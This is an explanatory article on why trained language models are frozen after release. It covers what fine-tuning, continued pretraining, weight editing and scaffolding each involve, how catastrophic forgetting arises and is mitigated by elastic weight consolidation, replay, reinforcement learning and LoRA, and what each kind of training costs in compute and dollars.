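# Why large pretrained models are hard to update after training, and what fine-tuning or revising them costs

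## What it means for a trained model to be fixed

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that wrap software around such models. A developer trains a model at great expense and releases it, and from then on the numbers inside it normally stay the same, however many people use it. Some engineers conclude that if the model stays the same, improvement has to come from the instructions, documents and tools around it. Whether they are right depends on what "fixed" means, what it costs to change a model after training, and how much the surrounding software can do instead.

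### Weights, and how training sets them

A large model contains billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, describes a network of simple connected units in which each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights are random at the start of training. A model reads and writes text in tokens, usually words or parts of words, and its weights determine how probable each next token is for a given input.

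Training corrects the weights by small steps. The training software feeds the model a stretch of real text and compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. The loss is a number that measures how far off the model was. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep training language models, give the standard formula:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

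Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1.

The software then computes the gradient, which states for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

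$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.800, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight after one step is 0.798. Developers have to tune the learning rate, and they average the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step, according to course slides from ÚFAL (2025), a computational linguistics institute in Prague. The loss covers only the text in that batch, and the formula has no term that preserves what the model learned from other text. This is the underlying cause of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

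Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this step over a very large body of text. The resulting model has a broad command of language and much general knowledge, but Chen and colleagues note that it can do little more than complete a passage. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, lowering the same kind of loss on the response. Then they train it on preferences or rewards. One common method fits a separate reward model to people's judgements and adjusts the language model to score well with it, while limiting how far each update can go. Another skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Efforts to improve capabilities increasingly focus on post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's international scientific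 review.

Every assistant on the market is a pretrained model whose developer went on to change its weights. Models are hard to update, but developers can still change them after pretraining, and the weights are fixed only at release.

### Why a conversation changes no weight

When someone asks a released model a question, the software passes the text through the network, draws the next token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes no loss or gradient and does not change the weights. The model's context is all the text available to it for one response. This usually begins with a system prompt, which consists of standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text.

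Context can change a model's output a great deal. A few worked examples in the prompt may be enough for a model to do a task it would otherwise do badly, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, distinguish this from training because "what changes is just the context and the activations in the network". Activations are temporary values that the network computes while producing an answer and then discards. Praise or correction in a chat has no immediate effect on the weights either, though a developer may collect the feedback and train a later version on it.

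One consequence is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains nothing. A model's knowledge is also less reliable for the period just before that date. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so the training data has less about the most recent events. The cutoff applies only to what the model learned in its weights, so it can still answer questions about later events if the software searches the web and puts the results in the context.

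It also applies to one version of a model and not to a product line. Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5* on June 9, 2026, with a cutoff of January 2026. On September 1 it released *Claude Fable 5.1*, with a cutoff of June 2026. Fable 5 remained on offer beside its successor with its old cutoff, and Anthropic has promised not to retire it before June 2027. Nor does a new version always bring newer knowledge: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have the same cutoff, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

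A chatbot that "remembers" its user is reading stored notes, which are supplied as context without any change to its weights. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts that the software saved on cues such as an explicit request. A year later, OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts, the company added a background process that composes notes from past chats. The 2026 version also updates old notes, so a note about a planned trip to Singapore in July is later revised to record that the user went in July 2026. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". Claude's memory is also a separate database, and Transformer compares Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his own skin. Users can delete such notes more simply than anyone can delete a fact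 from the weights, although OpenAI warns that the same fact may survive in an old chat, a file or a connected app.

### The argument for working around the model

The case for leaving the weights alone fits in four lines:

1. A model's weights stay frozen from release onward.
2. Changing them costs a great deal, or damages abilities that the model already has.
3. The software around the model is cheap and quick to change, and a developer can undo the change.
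4. So developers adapt the software and leave the model as it is.

Engineers call this software scaffolding, or a harness. It includes prompts, memory files, tools, control code, and retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and adding the results to the context. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, describes a camp of "context engineers" who hold the even stronger view that the model is a "fixed black box" and that changing the input is the only way to get anything new out of it. Raffel offers this as a caricature, alongside a post-training camp that is just as sure it can repair any base model with enough further training.

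The argument for keeping a model fixed is older than ChatGPT. In the years after 2018, people usually applied a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a comparatively small dataset, with a separate copy for each task. Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* argued that storing and serving all those copies became impractical as models grew, whereas a single frozen model could serve every task if each task had its own prompt.

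Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues at AI21 Labs made the fuller case, including both premises 2 and 3, in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (2022), which already used the phrase "external scaffolding". They gave two reasons to leave the weights alone. The first is that a frozen model cannot forget. The second is that a frozen model is easier to extend. A fine-tuned model that is given a new task may no longer do the old ones, so the developer has to retrain it on all the tasks together. Because training sometimes cost millions of dollars, they judged it "clearly infeasible" to do this repeatedly.

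They backed the case with three experiments:

- They trained a small network to read each input and generate a tailored prompt, made of numbers and not words, for a frozen model with 7 billion weights. Its average score over a large collection of language tasks was 61.9, against 61.6 for T0++, a model with 11 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same collection. The frozen model was well ahead on judging sentiment and behind on summarization.
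- They gave a frozen model with 17 billion weights the most relevant of a set of retrieved documents. It answered 51.6% of the questions in a standard test exactly right. A fine-tuned system that used the same retrieval method scored 51.4%.
- They ran a frozen model twice on each question, with a small trained network to carry the first result into the second pass. Without any documents to consult, its score on the same test rose from 21.6% to 26.0%.

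In 2022, these results were good evidence that fine-tuning was often unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence for the current claim that prompts and code can replace training. In the document test, the frozen model was far larger than its rival, which had fewer than a billion weights. Levine and colleagues explained that fine-tuning a huge model to read a hundred documents at once would have taken too much compute, but this means the test compares two compute budgets as much as two methods. More important, their scaffolding was also built by gradient training, and the prompt generator alone had about 25 million trained weights. They even counted low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals untouched, as a frozen-model method, though most people today would call it fine-tuning. The experiments support the narrower claim that a large network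 can be kept intact while something small is trained beside it.

The judgement about repeated retraining is also outdated, at least for the richest developers. Anthropic released a new model in its Fable line less than three months after the previous one and moved the cutoff forward by five months. The dates don't show whether it trained the newer model from scratch or continued training an older one.

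*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes current practice as a cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying a model. The model does not learn while people outside the developer are using it. Developers update it in discrete phases, by gathering feedback, fine-tuning a new version, evaluating that version and releasing it. Freezing ensures that the model people use is the one the evaluators tested. Premise 1 is therefore true of each version, even if the developer keeps releasing new ones.

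### Three senses of "fixed"

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that the weights cannot be changed, that changing them well is costly, and that developers choose not to change them.

A trained model can be changed, because its weights are numbers in a file and anyone who has the file can overwrite them. In a 2026 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspected the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and rewrote some of them directly, without any training. According to Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026), it changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites follow-up work that traced the gain to the removal of loops in the model's reasoning,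 under test conditions that had made the starting score abnormally low. The edit taught the model no mathematics, but a tiny change to the file still had a large effect. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited itself and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen.

Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested leading models on 42 tasks of reading and rewriting networks by hand. The models could write tiny control programs that worked, but they could not yet patch language models reliably or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Gradient training is a far more mature method, but Chen and colleagues call a full repeat of pretraining prohibitively expensive for frequent updates. They also describe cheaper ways to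 continue from an existing model. A developer can resume training with only some of the old data mixed in, as one reader of the site Transformer pointed out. The site therefore goes too far when it states that developers must retrain a model on all its old data plus the new.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to updating a deployed model is "loss of certification", which may outweigh the expense of computing time. After a model has been in service for a while, its operator has benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests that all refer to one exact set of weights. Changing the weights puts all of that work in question.

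Developers leave a trained model's weights unchanged partly by choice. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company never to update the weights behind an existing model name, and to release any new version under a new name. This gives customers a nearly stable product, though the same page warns that changes to the serving software, such as safety classifiers and the logic that picks tokens, can still slightly alter a model's behavior. Freezing the weights also protects the model from hostile users, who could teach it to be racist if every chat updated it.

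None of these reasons depends on training being difficult. Even if updates were free and flawless, a bank that had tested its software against one version of Claude would still want that version to stay the same. So the fact that released weights stay frozen (premise 1) is not evidence that changing them is expensive or harmful (premise 2). Premise 2 needs its own evidence, and the answer probably depends on the kind of update.

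It also matters who is asking. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot touch the weights unless the owner offers a way in, as Google does by letting customers of its Vertex AI platform adapt Gemini with LoRA. For many application developers the model is fixed simply because it belongs to someone else. The owner has five main routes, and all but a change of scaffolding produce new weights:

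- Retraining from scratch: start again from random weights and train on old and new data together.
- Continued pretraining: take a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and resume next-token training on a large amount of new text.
- Fine-tuning: train the existing model on a smaller set of examples or rewards, adjusting all its weights or only a small added set.
- Editing: compute a small, targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one fact or behavior and nothing else.
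- Changing the scaffolding: rewrite the prompts, documents, memory, tools or control code, and leave the weights as they are.

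## Why training on something new damages what was there

Each weight in a neural network helps produce the answers to many inputs. If each fact instead had its own weights, the way each name in a phone book has its own line, training with a loss that covers only the new text would do no harm. Sharing weights lets the network respond sensibly to inputs that never appeared in its training data, but it also means that a correction for one input changes the answers to others. Researchers call this interference, and its severe form is catastrophic forgetting.

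### Two weights and three facts

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes a pair of numbers $x=(x_1,x_2)$ and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its weights start at $w=(1,1)$. A "fact" is an input with its correct output:

- Old fact A: the input (1,1) should give 2.
- New fact B: the input (1,0) should give 3.
- Old fact C: the input (0,1) should give 1.

We'll leave C aside for now. At the start, the model gets A right, since 1 + 1 = 2, and B wrong, since it outputs 1 instead of 3. We then train it on B alone, with half the squared error as the loss. The slope of the loss is $w_1-3$ with respect to the first weight and zero with respect to the second, because B's second input is zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight moves from 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, approaching 3, while the second stays at 1. Training ends at $w=(3,1)$, where the model gets B right but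 outputs 4 for A. The loss didn't include the error on A, so nothing kept that error from growing.

When the model trains on A and B together, the loss includes both errors and reaches zero only where $w_1+w_2=2$ and $w_1=3$, which is at $w=(3,-1)$. The model could always have fit both facts, but the loss on B alone did not favor the weights that do so. Mixing old examples into new training like this is called replay.

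Fact C is harder to accommodate. The model had C right at the start too, but C needs $w_2=1$, B needs $w_1=3$, and A needs the two weights to add up to 2, so no pair of weights fits all three facts. The best compromise in squared error is $w=(7/3,\,1/3)$, which misses every fact by two thirds. Replay can only spread the error among the facts, because the model doesn't have the capacity to fit them all. If the model had a third weight, a constant added to every output, then $w=(1,-1)$ with a constant of 2 would fit all three.

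### Springs on the important weights

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that include a 2. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones. For a while it even got 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 wrong, though both sums appear in both sets. In a companion experiment, the network easily learned two lists of paired items when they trained it on both together. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections, but none of these solved the problem.

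The best-known attempt to prevent forgetting without replaying old examples came from DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on a new task B:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(\theta_1-a_1)^2 + F_2(\theta_2-a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

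Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on B, and the brackets hold one term for every weight. For the first weight, $\theta_1$ is the current value, $a_1$ is the value at the end of training on the old task A, and $F_1$ estimates how sharply the loss on A would rise if that weight changed. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value and are stiffer for weights that mattered more to A.

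"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested a penalty on changing a network's weights, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. The first tests used images of handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed way, so the network had to relearn how to read digits. Ordinary training destroyed performance on the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much of the old task but left the network unable to learn the new one properly. With the weighted penalty, the network learned many shuffles in a row, and its errors rose only modestly. On ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant at least human level at every game, ordinary training never got above 1. The agent trained with the weighted penalty learned to play several.

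The method does less well in the two-weight model. Both weights matter equally to A, so the penalty resists changes to each equally, and with $\lambda=1$ training on B ends at $w=(2,1)$. B comes out as 2 instead of 3, and A as 3 instead of 2. Raising one weight by 2 and lowering the other by 2 would leave A unchanged, but the penalty treats each weight separately and doesn't account for this. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected large networks to have many equally good settings, one of which probably lies close to the old one, but a model with two weights doesn't offer that choice.

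The method also needs old data, or a stand-in for it, to estimate $F$. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to LoRA and estimated $F$ from substitute datasets. With the penalty, LoRA scored roughly 4 percentage points higher on the old material than without it.

### Replay without stored data

Replay puts the old task back into the loss directly, by training on stored examples of it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this impractical for a long series of tasks, because the store of examples would have to grow with each task. Chen and colleagues add that keeping raw samples can raise privacy problems. A company that fine-tunes someone else's open model usually has no access to the pretraining data.

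Language models offer a way around this because pretraining teaches them to produce text that resembles their training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) froze a copy of the model before each new round of training, generated text from the copy, and used that text as the old data. The equivalent in the two-weight model would be to feed (1,1) to the original model and keep its output, 2, as a target while training on B, which requires no record of the original lesson.

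Their training loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{downstream}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

$L_{\text{downstream}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the new material, and $\lambda$ again sets how much the old material counts. For $L_{\text{replay}}$ they compared the next-token loss on the replayed text with a KL penalty. This uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

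$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The frozen copy gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$, and the model in training gives it $q(t)$. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token. If the frozen copy splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the model in training gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. The KL penalty compares the probabilities of all tokens at each point in the replayed text, while the next-token loss scores only the token that comes next, so the penalty provides a steadier training signal from the same text.

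In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, the model lost its ability to do the earlier tasks as it learned each new one, but with self-generated replay it forgot none of them. Marek and colleagues then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty did the most to prevent forgetting, whether the text was real or self-generated.

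Their most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open assistant from Meta, which they trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Post-training had taught the model to answer users rather than write documents. But when Marek and colleagues gave it only the special marker that opens a document, it produced text much like pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of that drop, and worked equally well with the model's own text and with training data from OLMo 3, another, fully public model. Using the next-token loss on the OLMo text, however, caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest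 that this gave the model a second unfamiliar body of text to learn, whereas the KL penalty only kept its existing predictions from changing.

Replay also lets developers train faster. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but the model needs more steps to learn the same material. In experiments on models with 6 million weights, halving the rate below a certain point doubled the number of steps without improving retention. Mixing replay into each batch let the models train at a high rate and reach the target sooner without much forgetting.

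Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can help a model learn a new task when data for that task is scarce, even though part of the training goes to old material. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. Mixing general web text into the fine-tuning stage lowered the loss on that domain. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new data to achieve the same gain, depending on the domain. In tests with 8-billion-weight Llama models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and Basque question answering by up to 2%.

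Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons why replaying old text helps. It slightly dampens an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from overfitting a small dataset. The benefit largely vanished when most of the new material had already appeared during pretraining. Replay also takes more computing time. If half the steps use old text, training on the same new data takes twice as many steps.

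### When the model is full

Replay can't add capacity to a full model, and Marek and colleagues found this limit in language models. They cite estimates that current models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which gives a model with 6 million weights a capacity of about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per weight, and fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. They compared it with a model that had seen only 20 tokens per weight. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by losing English. Changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much English it lost and how much Spanish it gained. Under a strong penalty, the fullest models failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

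Developers often train small models well beyond the roughly 20 tokens per weight that makes the best use of a training budget, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, and trained each one to follow instructions. Before this fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. Afterwards, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token one. It was about level with the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining had brought little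 or no benefit for this purpose.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had trained longer. Noise contains no new facts, so a shortage of storage space can't be the whole explanation. A model that has stored more may also depend more on the exact values of its weights. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

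The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, which were tested at up to 3 trillion training tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller model. The larger models' size may have prevented the effect, or they may not have been trained on enough tokens for it to appear.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Two models can do equally well on a new task but differ greatly in how much of their earlier ability they have lost. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching the same task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement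 learning barely changed scores on unrelated tests. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused considerably more forgetting, especially in mathematics.

One explanation for why reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised training is that most tasks have many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning samples from what the model already tends to write, so it settles on acceptable answers close to the model's existing habits. Supervised training on supplied answers can pull the model toward a distant style that is no more correct. A toy experiment tested this with images of digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning let the network keep whichever even labels it already favored. Supervised training pushed it toward an arbitrary choice of labels, and the network lost more of its unrelated ability to recognize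 items of clothing than it did under reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each model's outputs on the new task had shifted from its original ones. This shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy network and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the toy network, depending on the measure. When the network was instead given supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that staying close to the original outputs is what reduces forgetting, and that reinforcement learning is just one way to do so.

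*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but its correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker, at 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach a model a fact it would almost never guess, such as the name of a newly elected president, because it can only reward answers the model already gives occasionally.

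### Damage in the output layer

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting to a language model's last layer. This layer holds a row of weights, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses each row to compute a score for its token, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When a developer trains a mostly English model on Korean text, making the correct Korean token more probable makes every other token less probable. English tokens are hardly ever the correct answer in this text, so training repeatedly pushes their scores down and almost never back up.

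Each push is tiny, but Adam, a widely used method for turning gradients into training steps, magnifies it. Leaving out a term that gently shrinks all weights, the step is:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, and $\sqrt{v}$ is the gradient's typical recent size. When the gradients all point the same way, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are nearly equal in size, so the weight moves by almost the full learning rate $\eta$ however small the gradient is. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero, but its default of $10^{-8}$ is usually too small to matter. If the typical gradient is $5\times10^{-8}$, the weight still moves by 83% of a full step. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer alone, which cuts that movement to about 0.05% of a full step.

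This change prevented between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights that were trained on Korean. It usually didn't slow the learning of Korean, although two of six runs of the smallest model benefited little and learned less. An even smaller model forgot so much at its normal learning rate that the method failed. In one model, combining the change with 1% replay prevented 80% of the forgetting. Trying to repair the output rows after training recovered less than 5%.

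The change to the output layer suits updates in which much of the old vocabulary is rare. In the 410-million-weight model, the average loss on old text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. The increase was larger when more of the old tokens were rare in the new data. When Han and colleagues trained models on ordinary English instructions, most of the forgetting came from the body of the network, and the change to the output layer prevented at most 15% of the forgetting. Weights in the body support both old abilities and new learning, as both weights do in the two-weight model, so limiting changes to them can also limit the new learning.

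### Does LoRA forget less?

Since LoRA leaves the original weights alone, one would expect it to forget less than full fine-tuning. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that it often does, at a price. They trained Llama-2-7B with both methods, choosing the best learning rate for each:

- After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on three tests of its older abilities. The largest LoRA version averaged 61.7%. On new programming problems the order reversed, with 26.3% for full fine-tuning and 22.4% for LoRA.
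- After a similar amount of mathematical text, the two methods had forgotten almost equally. Full fine-tuning had learned far more, reaching 29.3% on a set of word problems against 20.3% for LoRA.

LoRA was therefore the better bargain for code and the worse one for mathematics.

Marek and colleagues found the opposite in their 205-million-weight model, where LoRA "learns less and forgets more" than ordinary fine-tuning. But they used one very low learning rate for every method, and LoRA often needs a higher one. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, the best rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate. It does show that training fewer weights does not always prevent forgetting, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that how far the weights move is a poor predictor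 of forgetting.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) partly reconcile these results in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. After a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both had learned the task equally well. But it forgot more at high learning rates, and also when they trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, on six tasks in a row and merged LoRA's changes into the weights after each one. They traced the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new patterns in the weights unlike any in the original model. In one Llama model, shrinking the strongest of these after training removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%.

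Han and colleagues found a simpler reason for much of LoRA's good record. LoRA normally leaves the output layer frozen, and when they trained that layer too, at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold. A developer making one moderate update can therefore expect LoRA to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but usually to teach the model less as well. For a series of merged updates, the evidence so far favors full fine-tuning.

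### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones behind Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Most of the models Marek and colleagues trained had at most 46 million weights, and only their Verilog test used a model on the scale of a billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their rule holds for frontier models.

The basic mechanism should hold at any size, because frontier models also learn by gradient steps on shared weights. The amount of forgetting is much harder to predict from smaller models. Size itself seems to reduce forgetting, since among models that Marek and colleagues had pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. But large models can also appear more resistant to forgetting than they are because researchers train them only briefly on new data. In the experiments of Han and colleagues,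 the loss of a model with 12 billion weights on old text had risen only a little after 40 million tokens of Korean, but by nearly twice as much after 160 million. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a frontier model's capacity is already used without knowing how many weights it has and how many tokens it trained on.

Frontier developers have a large advantage because they can keep their original training data and replay it. If the model also has spare capacity, forgetting mainly means extra computation for them. People who fine-tune an open model usually have to replay text the model generates or substitute other text, and the evidence that this works in a finished assistant comes mostly from the Verilog test.

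Neither group can learn much from these experiments about the effects of a tenth or hundredth update in a row. Marek and colleagues mostly added a single new task, and they warn that a long series of tasks could cause a different problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new.

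## What changed weights cost to train and to run

Replay prevents much of the forgetting that an update would otherwise cause, but it adds computing time. How much the added time matters depends on the size of the update. Training a model from scratch can take more than a million times as much computation as fine-tuning it on a small dataset.

### Six operations per weight per token

Researchers estimate the computation in a training run with a short rule:

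$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues explain where the six comes from. The forward pass through the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass, which finds the gradient, takes two more multiplications and two more additions per weight. One pair carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other gives the gradient for the weight itself. The total is six operations per weight per token. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which becomes significant in long texts.

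Take a model with 70 billion weights that uses all of them for every token. The rule gives these costs for three kinds of training:

| Training | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3×10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $17.5 million |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 4.2×10²² | 29,000 | $116,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2×10¹⁸ | 3 | $12 |

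Most AI training runs on chips called GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. The table assumes that each GPU does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. It also assumes a price of $3.99 per GPU-hour. Together AI, which rents out chips and hosts open models, listed that price in *Pricing* in late November 2026 for an H100 without a long-term commitment.

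Both assumptions could be well off. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars in the same way:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. For pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, they assume 15% to 35%. At 15%, the run from scratch would take nearly 12 million GPU-hours and cost about $47 million. Rental prices also change. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, the run from scratch would cost about $10 million.

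None of this changes the ratios. The fine-tuning job is still 10,000 times smaller than the continued pretraining, which is 150 times smaller than the run from scratch. Mixing equal amounts of old and new text into the continued pretraining doubles its cost to about $233,000, still little more than 1% of the cost of starting again.

The rule fits reinforcement learning less well because the model has to generate its own answers before learning from them, and generating text uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower chip utilization for this kind of training.

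### What frontier developers pay

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, produced xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. It took about 5×10²⁶ operations, some 80 times as many as the run from scratch in the table. Newer models may well have taken more, since Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

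Renting enough H100s to perform 5×10²⁶ operations, at $3.99 an hour each, would cost about $1.4 billion. A company that owns its chips pays less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, which spread the hardware's price over its working life and add the cost of energy. By these estimates, the most expensive training run known as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

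The final run is also a small part of what it costs to develop a model. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research computing budgets went to the final training runs of released models:

- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent $216 million over a year, of which 12.3% went to final runs.
- MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent $141 million over a year, of which 22.6% went to final runs. Without its video models the share was about 12%.

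The rest went to trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research, and models the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins of error, but final runs took a minority of the money in all three cases.

A developer that already has a working recipe could repeat the final run on newer data for about a tenth of what the first version cost, because most of the money pays for working out a better recipe. This is probably true of updates too, since someone has to find out how much old text to replay and which learning rate to use. If the final run were also 10% of an update's budget, the $116,000 of continued pretraining in the table would be part of a project costing more than $1 million.

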